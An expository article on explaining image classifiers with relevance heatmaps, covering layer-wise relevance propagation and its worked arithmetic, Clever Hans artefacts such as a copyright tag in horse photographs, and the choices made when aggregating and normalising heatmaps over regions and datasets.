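# Explaining image classifiers by aggregating relevance heatmaps over regions and datasets

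## Relevance heatmaps and the reasons to aggregate them

A relevance heatmap shows how much each pixel of an image contributed to one decision of an image classifier. Red usually marks pixels that counted towards the decision, and blue marks pixels that counted against it. Researchers compute heatmaps to check what a classifier relies on, for instance whether it labels a photograph "boat" because of the boat or the water underneath. Since each heatmap covers only one image and one decision, researchers aggregate heatmaps to learn how the classifier behaves in general. They do this by combining the heatmaps' scores over regions of an image, over the images of a class or over a whole dataset.

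### What a classifier outputs and what a heatmap adds

An image classifier takes in an image as a list of numbers, the brightness of every pixel in every colour channel, and returns a score for each class. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, interpret the score as the amount of evidence for or against the class. The program then either accepts every class whose score passes a threshold or picks the class with the highest score. Each score is a single number for the whole image, so it does not show where in the image the evidence is.

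An attribution method takes a classifier, an image and one chosen output, and computes a signed number for every pixel, called the pixel's relevance. The heatmap displays these numbers as an image. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, defined positive relevance as evidence that the class is present and negative relevance as evidence that it is absent. For example, in a classifier that separates urban scenes from all others, buildings and cars would have positive relevance and trees negative relevance (Samek, Arras and colleagues, *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*). The heatmap also depends on the chosen output. A photograph of a cyclist has one heatmap for "person" and another for "bicycle", and the same pixel can have positive relevance in one and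 negative relevance in the other.

A heatmap describes the classifier, not the scene. If a classifier recognises boats by the water, an accurate heatmap for "boat" marks the water in red, and one that highlighted the hull would be wrong, even if it looked sensible. Heatmaps also give limited information. Samek and Müller (2019) point out in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* that they show which pixels mattered but not whether two pixels mattered separately or only in combination, and that a person still has to recognise the red patch as a wheel or a line of text.

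### Layer-wise relevance propagation by hand

The attribution method that Bach and colleagues introduced is layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). It starts from the output score and distributes it backwards through the network, layer by layer, until it reaches the pixels. A neuron in such a network computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a simple nonlinear function to it. The most common function is the rectifier, which leaves positive sums as they are and replaces negative ones with zero. If neuron $i$ has activation $a_i$ and the connection from $i$ to $k$ has weight $w_{ik}$, then $i$ contributed $a_i w_{ik}$ to the sum at $k$. The basic LRP rule hands $i$ the same fraction of $k$'s relevance:

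$$R_{i \leftarrow k} = \frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}} \, R_k$$

The sum in the denominator runs over all inputs $h$ of neuron $k$. A neuron that feeds several others receives a portion of relevance from each, so its total relevance is $R_i = \sum_k R_{i \leftarrow k}$. The relevance of the output neuron is the score $f(x)$.

A simple example network has two input pixels, two hidden neurons A and B, and one output neuron. Pixel 1 has the value 4 and pixel 2 the value 1. Neuron A weights both pixels by 1, so its value is 4 + 1 = 5. Neuron B weights pixel 1 by 2 and pixel 2 by −1, so its value is 8 − 1 = 7. The output neuron weights A by −1 and B by 1, so the score is −5 + 7 = 2.

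The backward pass distributes the relevance of 2 in proportion to each contribution. A contributed −5 to the total of 2, so it receives −5/2 of the relevance, which is −5. B contributed 7, so it receives 7/2 of the relevance, which is 7. Pixel 1 supplied four fifths of A's sum and pixel 2 supplied one fifth, so A's relevance of −5 splits into −4 and −1. Pixel 1 supplied 8 to B's sum of 7 and pixel 2 supplied −1, so B's relevance of 7 splits into 8 and −1.

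| | Through A | Through B | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel 1 | −4 | +8 | +4 |
| Pixel 2 | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Sum | −5 | +7 | +2 |

The two pixels together have a relevance of 2, exactly the score. This property is conservation, and for an image with pixels $p$ it reads

$$\sum_p R_p = f(x)$$

Relevance is also conserved at every layer from the output back to the input. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, compare this to an electrical circuit, where as much current leaves each node as enters it. Because of conservation, relevance has the same unit as the score. A pixel with relevance +4 accounts for four points of the score, and the summed relevance of several pixels is the number of points they account for together.

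In real networks the equation is only approximate. Many neurons add a constant, the bias, to their sum, which cannot be attributed to any pixel. The basic rule also fails when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, because the denominator approaches zero and the fractions become very large. A common variant, the ε-rule, prevents this by slightly enlarging the denominator, but loses a little relevance. Another, the αβ-rule, redistributes positive and negative contributions separately.

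A heatmap can satisfy conservation and still be wrong. Bach and colleagues give the example of a rule that divides the score in proportion to the size of each contribution, ignoring its sign. In the small network above, this rule would give pixel 1 a relevance of 1.33 and pixel 2 a relevance of 0.67. The sum is still 2, but pixel 2 now looks like evidence for the class when it is evidence against it.

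### Contribution and sensitivity

LRP measures a pixel's contribution, which is how much of the score the pixel accounts for. Sensitivity analysis, an older technique, can give very different results because it uses the gradient, the rate at which the score changes when the pixel changes, and usually squares it. In the small network, one more unit of brightness in pixel 1 raises the score by 1, and one more unit in pixel 2 lowers it by 2, so the squared sensitivities are 1 and 4. Pixel 2 has the higher sensitivity, although the score is positive because of pixel 1. The sensitivities add up to 5, which is the squared length of the gradient and has no fixed relation to the score.

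Montavon and colleagues use the example of a car classifier to distinguish sensitivity from contribution. Sensitivity analysis addresses the question "what makes this image more/less a car?", while a measure of contribution addresses the more basic question "what makes this image a car?". The difference is clearest for a linear classifier, whose score is a weighted sum of the pixel values. A pixel's contribution is its weight times its value, $w_i x_i$, while its sensitivity depends only on the weight. A black pixel therefore contributes nothing but keeps its full sensitivity. The sensitivity map is also identical for every image, so averaging the maps of a thousand images gives the same map as a single image.

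Multiplying the gradient by the pixel value converts a measure of sensitivity into a measure of contribution. For the small network this gives 1 × 4 = 4 and −2 × 1 = −2, the same values as LRP. Samek and colleagues show that gradient times input and the basic LRP rule give the same result in any network of rectifier neurons without biases. They also show why practitioners prefer other LRP rules for deep networks. When they fed successive video frames of a weightlifter to VGG-16, a widely used 16-layer network, the gradient for "barbell" fluctuated much faster than the score, so a heatmap built directly on that gradient would also be noisy.

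An aggregate can reveal different things depending on whether it sums relevance or sensitivity. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) followed networks as they learned the Atari game Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks. Over six training runs, the relevance that LRP assigned to the tunnel at the edge of the wall rose as the networks learned to dig one. Sensitivity analysis of the same networks gave no response on the tunnel, so summing sensitivity would have missed this change in strategy. Around the ball, it highlighted the places where the ball would have changed the predicted score most, more than the ball itself.

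### Two classifiers and a copyright tag

A case from *Analyzing Classifiers*, by Lapuschkin, Binder and colleagues, recurs in most of the literature on aggregated heatmaps. The team compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs with 20 classes of everyday objects and a box marked around each object. The first was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that describes small patches of the image numerically, condenses these descriptions into one long vector and applies a linear decision rule to it. The team trained it on the benchmark's training and validation photographs. The second was a deep neural network already trained on ImageNet, a far larger collection with 1,000 classes, which the team trained further on the 2012 edition of PASCAL VOC. Because the classifiers differ in both training data and design, either could explain a difference in what they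 rely on.

Both classifiers were tested on the 2007 test photographs and scored by average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks the images. It reaches 100 per cent for "horse" only if every photograph with a horse scores higher than every photograph without one. Over all classes the deep network was clearly better, with a mean of 72.12 against 59.99 for the Fisher vector classifier. For "sheep" the scores were 74.04 and 49.58, but for "horse" they were nearly equal, at 81.60 and 80.45. On these figures, someone who only needed to find horses would have had little reason to prefer one classifier over the other.

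About a fifth of the horse photographs, however, have a copyright tag at the bottom, often in the left corner. The organisers had collected the photographs automatically from Flickr, where horse pictures very often had a watermark. Such a tag is an artefact, a feature that accompanies a label only because of how the data were collected or processed. The Fisher vector classifier had learned to use the tag as evidence for "horse", but the deep network had not. The test could not reveal this because its photographs came from the same source and had the same tags.

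Researchers call this Clever Hans behaviour, after a horse that became famous around 1900 for apparently being able to count. Hans picked up the answer from the reactions of the person asking, and was right about 90 per cent of the time. In a classifier, Clever Hans behaviour means reaching correct answers through an artefact or another accidental correlation. The answers stay correct only as long as the correlation holds. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) reports that this behaviour is also common in safety-critical medical tasks, so it is not limited to one old benchmark.

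### Why single heatmaps are not enough

A single heatmap can be enough to show that something is wrong. In Samek and Müller's example, the heatmap of a horse photograph with the copyright tag is red in the corner and pale on the animal. But a viewer may not come across such a heatmap. If a fifth of the horse photographs carry the tag, a random selection of five contains no tagged photograph about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). A viewer who does see one cannot tell from it how many horse photographs the classifier treats this way, or what it uses when there is no tag. Classifiers do use different evidence for different images of a class. Lapuschkin and colleagues found that a deep network recognised ships sometimes by the wheelhouse and sometimes by the sails or the bow.

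Heatmaps can be computed quickly, but large datasets produce too many for a person to inspect. On VGG-16, Samek and colleagues produced 204 heatmaps per second with LRP, 5.8 with integrated gradients, which accumulates gradients along a path towards the image, and 2.4 with occlusion, which covers one patch after another. At the LRP rate, a million heatmaps take less than an hour and a half to compute, but a person who looked at each for ten seconds would need about 2,800 hours.

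People miss things even in a small dataset. The copyright tag went unnoticed for almost a decade in a benchmark that the whole field used. Lapuschkin and colleagues later looked through heatmaps for all 20 PASCAL VOC classes for *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors* and still overlooked that their deep network, which had seemed sound, partly recognised aeroplanes by the padding at the image borders. They found this only when they analysed the heatmaps by computer.

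*A matter of attitude* (2023) observes that papers commonly print only a handful of example heatmaps, and that none of the articles it follows in its visual comparison explain how they chose theirs. A method may therefore look good only on the class or image shown. The paper drew correctly classified images at random instead. This avoids cherry-picking, but a random pair of images is still a very small sample, and the restriction to correct classifications leaves out the errors.

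Examples seem to help people least in predicting a classifier's errors. In the user study *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), participants looked at example images and predicted what a classifier would do with another one. They did better when the examples came with saliency maps, another name for heatmaps. Across all conditions, though, they were right in 79.4 per cent of the cases where the classifier had recognised the object, 46.9 per cent of its false alarms and only 36.7 per cent of the cases where it had missed the object. These figures pool people who saw maps with people who did not, so they don't measure harm done by the maps, but they suggest that a few examples give people too favourable a view of the classifier. The study concludes that nobody has properly worked out how to choose examples that represent a system well.

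How much summary is useful depends on who needs the explanation. Samek and Müller expect ordinary users to be content with a coarse picture of the most relevant regions, smoothed if necessary. Developers who want to repair a model need all the evidence, including the negative evidence, at the resolution of single pixels. In medicine, a patient might want to hear that a blood sugar value is too high, while a doctor might want to see an unusual relation between several blood values. Hospitals, or a regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration, are less interested in any one patient than in the patterns the system has learned from many. Samek and Müller base this argument on plausible cases, not a survey, and the groups' needs overlap more than it suggests, since developers also need the aggregate to find which of a million heatmaps deserve a close look.

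Researchers call an explanation of one decision local and an account of the classifier's general behaviour global. The title of *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) uses "semi-global" for the level in between. Three main methods turn local heatmaps into broader summaries. Summing the relevance inside regions, such as the box around an object and the background outside it, reduces a heatmap to a few numbers. Averaging the heatmaps of many images pixel by pixel shows where in the frame relevance tends to lie. Clustering the heatmaps, as Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) does, groups images that the classifier recognises by similar evidence.

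## Making heatmaps comparable before adding them

Summing, averaging and clustering all treat the relevance of different pixels, and usually of different images, as amounts of the same quantity. Whether that is justified depends on choices the analyst makes beforehand: which output to explain, which images to include, how to merge the colour channels, what to do with negative relevance, and whether to rescale each heatmap. Two analysts with the same classifier and images can reach quite different results if they make these choices differently.

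### Score or probability

A network that picks one class out of many usually ends with a softmax function, which converts the class scores $z_1, \dots, z_n$ into probabilities:

$$y_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_i e^{z_i}}$$

An attribution method can explain either the score $z_c$ or the probability $y_c$. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, generally favour the probability for gradient-based methods, partly because probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. With two classes, scores of 5 and 2 give the first class a probability of 95.3 per cent, and so do scores of 105 and 102. Two networks can therefore produce the same probabilities even if a pixel raises all of one network's scores by the same amount and none of the other's. Their heatmaps for the score would differ, although the pixel affects neither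 network's probabilities.

*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) describes a network deliberately altered to have this defect. After the alteration, its scores depended strongly on one corner of the last pooling layer, while its probabilities stayed the same. Grad-CAM, which computes a coarse heatmap from the last convolutional layer, gave badly distorted heatmaps for the score and unchanged heatmaps for the probability. Adding up thousands of the distorted heatmaps would produce a bright corner, much like the one from the copyright tag in the horse photographs, even though the network's answers do not depend on that corner. Lerma and Lucas show that ordinary training could produce such differences, but they do not show that it does.

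The argument for the score concerns images on which the network is nearly certain. With two classes, the gradient of the probability is

$$\frac{\partial y_1}{\partial x} = y_1 (1 - y_1) \left( \frac{\partial z_1}{\partial x} - \frac{\partial z_2}{\partial x} \right)$$

The factor $y_1(1-y_1)$ is 0.045 at a probability of 95.3 per cent and 0.0001 at 99.99 per cent. If two images with these probabilities have equal score gradients, the second contributes about 450 times less than the first to a plain sum of probability gradients. Lerma and Lucas therefore suggest explaining the score for Grad-CAM and other methods with vanishing gradients, and the probability for integrated gradients, which does not have this problem. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that explaining the score gave better localisation for both kinds of method,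 so the choice for integrated gradients remains open.

For a method that conserves relevance, choosing between explaining the score and explaining the probability also affects the heatmap's total. A score has no upper limit, but relevance for the probability adds up to at most 1, so its total is nearly the same for images classified with high and very high confidence.

This choice doesn't arise for the two PASCAL VOC classifiers, because a photograph can show several classes at once and neither classifier uses a softmax. Lapuschkin and colleagues explained the raw score for each class. But one point of score may not mean the same thing in a Fisher vector classifier as in a deep network, so comparing the two requires ratios rather than raw sums.

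### Which class and which images

For a correctly classified image, the true class and the predicted class are the same. If the classifier labels a photograph of a horse "cow", the heatmap for "cow" shows the evidence for the wrong label, while the heatmap for "horse" shows the evidence for the correct label, which was too weak to change the prediction. Both heatmaps are useful, but a sum that mixes the two kinds is hard to interpret.

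In *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) explained the predicted answers of a network that answered questions about computer-generated scenes, such as what material a small sphere was made of. When they tuned the attribution methods, they kept only the questions that the network had answered correctly, to avoid noise from its errors. This filter is reasonable for testing attribution methods, but in an audit of a classifier it removes some of the best evidence. For example, if the Fisher vector classifier labelled a photograph "horse" when it contained a copyright tag but no horse, that would be a very clear sign that the tag matters.

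Summarizing only confident predictions may make a classifier look more focused than it usually is. When Arras and colleagues kept only answers with a probability above 0.99999, the fraction of relevance on the object in question generally rose and varied less.

Gibaru and Nyiri (2026), in *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*, kept only 200 of 581 photographs of cats and dogs to compare the relevance of heads and bodies. Of the rest, 257 had the head cut off by the crop, 98 showed too small a head or body, 24 were not labelled cat or dog by the network, and 2 had no box around the head. The results therefore apply to fairly complete views of animals that the network recognised.

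The choice of class can have little effect on a heatmap. On 50 photographs, Gibaru and Nyiri compared VGG-16's heatmaps for the top class and the runner-up, ignoring the sign of the relevance. The rank correlation was 0.76 with the basic LRP rule and 1.00 to two decimals with each of the five other rules they tested, so under those five rules both heatmaps ranked the pixels in almost the same order. An aggregate for "horse" computed with one of those five rules would mostly show what the network detects in horse photographs and would show little about what separates horses from cows.

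### Merging the colour channels

Many attribution methods return three relevance values for each pixel of a colour image, one for each channel. The analyst has to merge them into one. Suppose a pixel has relevance +3 in the red channel, −2 in the green and −2 in the blue:

| Merging by | Result | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | −1 | kept |
| Mean | −0.33 | kept |
| Maximum | +3 | kept only if all channels agree |
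| Largest absolute value | 3 | lost |
| Norm (root of the sum of squares) | 4.12 | lost |
| Squared norm | 17 | lost |

Overall, the pixel is slight evidence against the class, but four of the six results make it look like evidence for the class. Only the sum preserves the image's total relevance. The mean divides that total by three, which is harmless if every image has three channels.

*Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* (Tětková, Dreier and colleagues, 2024), a study of damaged barley grains, warns about the loss of sign. Arras and colleagues found no consensus in the literature, so they tried ten ways of merging and reported the best one for each attribution method and measure. Squared norms did best on the fraction of relevance that fell on the right object. Part of this advantage may come from squaring itself, which increases the share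 of the larger values. If two regions have values of 3 and 1, the first has 75 per cent of the total before squaring and 90 per cent after. Arras and colleagues could also choose the best option because they knew where the relevance ought to be. Someone trying to find out what a classifier uses does not know this, so the plain sum is the safer default.

### Keeping or dropping negative relevance

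Suppose an object has a relevance of +5 and the background has −4. If analysts keep the signs, they will conclude that the background counts against the class. If they set negative values to zero, they will find all the relevance on the object. If they take absolute values, they will find 44 per cent of it on the background and could easily mistake this for support for the class.

Researchers who compare attribution methods often drop the sign of relevance values because some methods never produce negative ones. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024) keeps only positive relevance for this reason. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) takes absolute values instead. Others doubt that negative values are reliable. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026) sets negative values to zero, scales the rest to add up to one,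 and then sums the values inside the box around each object. Alternatives that kept the negative values predicted people's gaze less well.

None of these studies was designed to describe what a classifier relies on, and negative relevance is often informative for that purpose. In a photograph of a sheep and a person, Lapuschkin and colleagues found that the Fisher vector classifier gave the grass positive relevance for "sheep" and the human face negative relevance. Setting negative values to zero would have hidden the effect of the face. However, if an analyst keeps the signs and adds up heatmaps from many images, positive and negative relevance can cancel.

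The attribution method may also determine whether a heatmap contains negative relevance. On VGG-16, Gibaru and Nyiri found that half of the relevance was negative with the basic LRP rule, and none was with the version of the αβ-rule that propagates only positive contributions. A heatmap may therefore lack blue areas only because the rule cannot produce negative relevance.

### Normalisation

Classifiers give some images much higher scores than others, and conservation passes this difference on to the heatmaps. Suppose image A has a total relevance of 20, with 18 on the object, and image B has a total of 2, with 0.2 on the object. An analyst who pools the raw relevance finds

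$$\frac{18 + 0.2}{20 + 2} = 83\%$$

of it on the object. One who first computes the relevance share of the object in each image, and then averages the shares, finds

$$\frac{90\% + 10\%}{2} = 50\%$$

Pooling and plain averaging are both correct. Pooling also averages the shares, but it weights each image by its total relevance. If image $n$ has total relevance $T_n$ and share $s_n$, the pooled result is $\sum_n T_n s_n / \sum_n T_n$. The pooled result describes where the classifier's evidence is across all the images together, while the plain average describes a typical image.

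The weights can make an artefact look more or less important than it is. Suppose a fifth of the horse photographs have a tag and a total relevance of 20 each, while the rest have a total of 5 each. The tagged photographs then supply half of the pooled relevance. That share is a reasonable measure of how much of the evidence comes from tagged photographs, but it overstates how many photographs the tag affects.

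Weighting by relevance can also help to filter example images. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) used relevance to pick example images for parts of a network. Raw relevance favoured images that the network classified with high confidence. After normalisation, which removes this filter, images from outside the training data appeared more often. The paper therefore advises caution about normalising when the true labels are unknown.

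#### Dividing by the total

Dividing each heatmap by its total relevance turns region sums into shares. This works well when nearly all the relevance has the same sign. In the example with +5 on the object and −4 on the background, the total is only 1, so the shares are 500 per cent and −400 per cent. If the background's relevance changes to −4.9, the object's share becomes 5,000 per cent. At −5.1 the total is negative, and the object's share is −5,000 per cent, although its relevance is still +5.

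A single image whose total relevance is near zero can ruin an average. If nine images have an object share of 50 per cent and the tenth has 500 per cent, the average is 95 per cent. Totals near zero are not rare, because they occur wherever the score is close to zero, which for many classifiers is the boundary between accepting and rejecting a class.

Dividing by the sum of absolute values avoids the problem. It gives 5/9 = 56 per cent for the object and −44 per cent for the background, and no region can go beyond 100 per cent in either direction. But the result depends on whether the analyst takes absolute values per region or per pixel. If the object's +5 consists of pixels with +25 and −20, the object adds 45 to a sum of absolute pixel values instead of 5. Gibaru and Nyiri measured an extreme case on ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer convolutional network, where the absolute relevance under one LRP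 rule added up to 21 times the output in the median image. Most of the divisor was therefore relevance that cancelled out.

#### Dividing by the maximum

Dividing by the largest absolute value puts every heatmap between −1 and 1 and keeps the signs. This works better for displaying heatmaps than for adding them, because one extreme pixel sets the scale. For example, two heatmaps can each have a total relevance of 10, one with ten pixels of relevance 1 and the other with one pixel of relevance 5 and five pixels of relevance 1. After division, their totals are 10 and 2. Tětková and colleagues reduce the effect of outliers by using the 99th percentile instead of the maximum.

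Min-max scaling moves the lowest value of a heatmap to 0 and the highest to 1. On a signed heatmap that runs from −4 to 5, a pixel with no relevance ends up at 0.44. Even on maps without negative values, scaling can produce high values where there is little evidence. *Visual-TCAV* (2024) tested it on maps that show where an image contains a given concept, using 200 images with an artificial tag and 200 of the same classes without one. Scaling each map separately raised the values considerably on the images without a tag, because the highest value in every map becomes 1. Using the same limits for all images avoided this.

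*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) divides each heatmap by the root of its mean squared relevance, so that distances between heatmaps become comparable. *Fidelity of Ensemble Aggregation for Saliency Map Explanations using Bayesian Optimization Techniques* (2022) averages heatmaps from several attribution methods. Without normalisation, the method with the largest values dominates the average. One normalisation it considers, the z-score, subtracts each heatmap's mean and divides by its standard deviation. This is a poor choice for region sums, because every heatmap then sums to zero.

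#### Per image or over the dataset

An analyst can compute a separate divisor for each image or use one for the whole dataset. A single divisor only changes the unit, so the pooled result in the example with images A and B stays at 83 per cent whatever the divisor. Separate divisors change how much weight each image has in the pooled result.

In *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, Hägele, Seegerer and colleagues (2019) trained networks to recognise tumours in tissue patches of 200 by 200 pixels. They then joined the patches' heatmaps to cover tiles with sides of 1,000 to 2,000 pixels. They normalised whole tiles because the summed relevance of a patch is the network's evidence for the class there. Normalising each patch separately would have given a patch with hardly any evidence of cancer the same peak as one full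 of tumour cells. To compare tiles, they divided by the maximum over all heatmaps.

Their evaluation depended on this. They gave each of 8,486 annotated cells the mean relevance of a small circle around it, and measured how well a threshold on positive relevance separated cancer cells from the rest. Using one threshold for a whole tile makes sense only if the same value represents the same amount of evidence in every patch. They did normalise some of their illustrations locally, so the colours in those figures are on a different scale from the values they analysed.

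### Relevance that never reaches the pixels

Shares also depend on how much of the output the pixels receive. Attribution methods differ in what their scores add up to:

- LRP scores add up to exactly the explained output under two conditions, according to *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (2020): a rule that loses nothing, such as the basic rule, and a network without biases.
- Integrated gradients adds up to the difference between the output for the image and the output for a baseline, such as a black or grey image. The sum is only approximate, because the method replaces an integral with a finite number of steps. Arras and colleagues used up to 30,000 steps and discarded images whose total was still off by more than 1 per cent.
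- Grad-CAM, like sensitivity analysis, has no fixed total.

Gradient times input matches the basic LRP rule in rectifier networks without biases, but it fails in transformers because they use layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a layer's values and divides by the standard deviation. Doubling all the values barely changes the result, so the gradient in that direction and the sum of gradient times input are both close to zero. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) proves that gradient times input never conserves relevance through such a layer.

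Biases can account for a large part of the output even when the method works as intended. In the small network from the previous section, the two pixels had relevance +4 and −2, and the score was 2. If the output neuron also adds a bias of 3, the score rises to 5. The pixels' relevance is still +4 and −2, and the method assigns the other 3 points, or 60 per cent of the score, to the bias.

Gibaru and Nyiri measured this on VGG-16 with 200 photographs. For each rule, the relevance of the pixels and the biases together matched the output almost exactly, but the division between them varied greatly:

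| LRP rule | Output left with the biases | Negative relevance among pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Basic rule | 92% | 50% |
| αβ-rule, positive contributions only | 16% | 0% |
| αβ-rule with α = 2, modified to conserve relevance | 32% | 20% |
| Weights set by each neuron's activity | 10% | 0% |

With the basic rule, positive and negative pixel relevances nearly cancelled, and their total was only 8 per cent of the output. Dividing by such a small total is similar to the +5 and −4 example.

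The same data can therefore give two different shares. In Gibaru and Nyiri's cat and dog photographs, the head's median share of the output was 42 per cent under both rules. Its median share of the pixel relevance was 51 per cent under the rule that follows only positive contributions, but 46 per cent under the activity-based rule, because the biases took less. Someone who saw only the shares of pixel relevance might conclude that the first rule finds more evidence in the head.

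Relevance can also disappear without going to a bias. On ConvNeXt-Tiny, the positive-only rule lost 45 per cent of the output in the median image, at neurons that had no positive inputs to receive it. The usual αβ-rule can also create relevance. In a small example network with an output of 6, Gibaru and Nyiri found that the inputs received 18.

For the Fisher vector classifier, Lapuschkin and colleagues divided the bias of the final decision rule equally among all dimensions of the Fisher vector, then propagated it to the pixels. This brings the total relevance closer to the score, but some of each pixel's relevance then comes from a constant that doesn't depend on the image. They also chose a large ε of 100, which breaks exact conservation but gave the best heatmaps in a test that replaced the most relevant parts of the image first.

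### What to report

In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use attribution methods. Its items include the exact output, the baseline, any change to signs or scale, and the amount of approximation. They designed it for explanations of single predictions, so it has no item for how images are selected or weighted.

Small ambiguities can prevent someone from repeating a calculation. Lapuschkin and colleagues' outside-inside ratio compares the relevance per pixel outside and inside an object's box. They describe it as a measure of positive relevance, but their formula sums relevance of both signs. The order of steps can matter just as much. For a pixel with channel values +3, −2 and −2, setting negative values to zero before adding gives 3, while doing so after adding gives 0.

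To make a sum over heatmaps reproducible, a study has to give:

- the classifier, the output explained (score or probability) and the class (true or predicted);
- the number of images, the rule for choosing them, and the number excluded for each reason;
- the scaling of the input pixels, since gradient times input gives nothing to a pixel with the value zero, and centring the data changes which pixels those are;
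- the attribution method with all its settings, including the LRP rule for each layer, or the baseline and number of steps for integrated gradients;
- the method of merging channels, the treatment of negative values, and the order of the two;
- the formula for normalisation, whether it applies to each image or the whole dataset, and what happens to images with totals near zero;
- whether the result pools relevance or averages shares, and whether shares refer to the output or to the pixel total;
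- the average gap between the explained output and the relevance that reached the pixels.

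## Adding up relevance over the regions of one image

The heatmap of an image with 224 by 224 pixels consists of 50,176 numbers. Adding them up inside regions leaves a handful, for instance one for the horse in a photograph, one for the corner with the copyright tag and one for everything else. The region relevance of a set of pixels $M$ is

$$R(M) = \sum_{p \in M} R_p$$

### Conservation and pooling

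If the regions $M_1, \dots, M_K$ form a partition, so that every pixel belongs to exactly one of them, their sums only regroup the sum over all pixels:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} R(M_k) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \sum_{p \in M_k} R_p = \sum_p R_p = f(x)$$

Only the last step depends on the attribution method. The total is therefore the same for any partition, whether it follows the outline of the horse or cuts the photograph into random strips, so conservation is no reason to prefer one partition to another. If part of the score is assigned to biases, an analyst can treat them as one more region, as Gibaru and Nyiri do.

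Montavon and colleagues call this kind of summing pooling. The smallest case is adding the relevance of a pixel's three colour channels. Pooling also works for sensitivity analysis, but a region's sum is then part of the total sensitivity, not the score. Deconvolution and guided backpropagation, two other ways of passing a signal back through a network, don't decompose a total, so Montavon and colleagues list them as unsuitable for pooling. Both allow filtering, which keeps only the signal that passes through a chosen neuron or channel. Of the five techniques they compare, only relevance propagation allows both pooling and filtering.

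Summing over a region cancels some of the noise in a heatmap. *XRAI* (Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2019) computed integrated gradients for "cat" on a photograph of a cat and a dog. The heatmap had both positive and negative pixels, but their sum was positive over the box around the cat and negative over the box around the dog.

They also constructed a function of two pixels that equals 1 when both pixels have the value 127 and has random values of at most 0.5 at the other points of a grid. At the peak, both pixels are equally necessary, yet integrated gradients sometimes gave one of them no relevance. Their relevances always summed to 1. This is weaker evidence for region sums than it seems, because the two pixels make up the whole image, and integrated gradients fixes the total relevance by construction only for a whole image, not for a region within it.

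Region sums can also be unstable. Montavon and colleagues moved a handwritten "2" across the input of a network and summed the relevance in each of the four quadrants. The network's score changed little, but the quadrant sums varied strongly under sensitivity analysis and a simple gradient-based decomposition. Only a version of LRP gave sums that changed reasonably smoothly as the digit moved.

### Share, density and the outside-inside ratio

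A region can have a high sum because the classifier relies on it, because the score is high or because the region is large. Relevance share removes the effect of the score by dividing the region relevance by the total, $R(M) / \sum_p R_p$. Relevance density removes the effect of size by dividing it by the number of pixels, $R(M) / |M|$. Lapuschkin and colleagues combine two densities in the outside-inside ratio, which compares the pixels outside an object's bounding box, $M_{\text{out}}$, with those inside it, $M_{\text{in}}$:

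$$\mu = \frac{R(M_{\text{out}}) \, / \, |M_{\text{out}}|}{R(M_{\text{in}}) \, / \, |M_{\text{in}}|}$$

They take a high ratio as a sign that the classifier uses a lot of context, and a low one as a sign that it focuses on the object.

Suppose an image has 100 pixels and a total relevance of 10, of which 6 lies inside the box. The result depends on how large the box is:

| | Box of 20 pixels | Box of 60 pixels |
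|---|---|---|
| Relevance share of the box | 60% | 60% |
| Density inside | 6/20 = 0.30 | 6/60 = 0.10 |
| Density outside | 4/80 = 0.05 | 4/40 = 0.10 |
| Outside-inside ratio | 0.17 | 1 |

The small box has 60 per cent of the relevance on 20 per cent of the area, so the evidence is concentrated there. The large box has exactly what it would have if the relevance were the same everywhere. If the box covers a fraction $a$ of the image and has a relevance share $s$, the ratio is

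$$\mu = \frac{1-s}{1-a} \cdot \frac{a}{s}$$

The ratio equals 1 when a region's share of the relevance matches its share of the image area. It doesn't depend on the total relevance, so it is suitable for comparing a Fisher vector classifier with a deep network.

The share of relevance that falls inside a region is hard to judge without knowing how much of the image the region covers. Gibaru and Nyiri measured how much of VGG-16's absolute relevance fell on the animal in 200 pet photographs, and found 74 per cent with the basic LRP rule and 82 per cent with the rule that follows only positive contributions. A random heatmap scored 58 per cent, because the animals filled that much of the average photograph. Gibaru and Nyiri call their version of the share "relevance mass accuracy", and *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (2021) lists the share inside a bounding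 box as the "Energy Game".

The effect of size is especially clear in brain scans because brain areas differ greatly in volume. In *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation for Explaining Deep Neural Network Decisions*, Böhle, Eitel and colleagues (2019) trained a network to recognise Alzheimer's disease and summed its relevance over each brain area. The sums correlated strongly with the size of the areas, so the team also computed relevance density by dividing each sum by the area's size. They suggest that low relevance spread over a large area may be statistical fluctuation, while a dense cluster in a small area may point to a sign of the disease. *Higher performance for women than men in MRI-based Alzheimer’s disease detection* also uses densities and, for comparison, includes the motor cortex, which the disease affects late.

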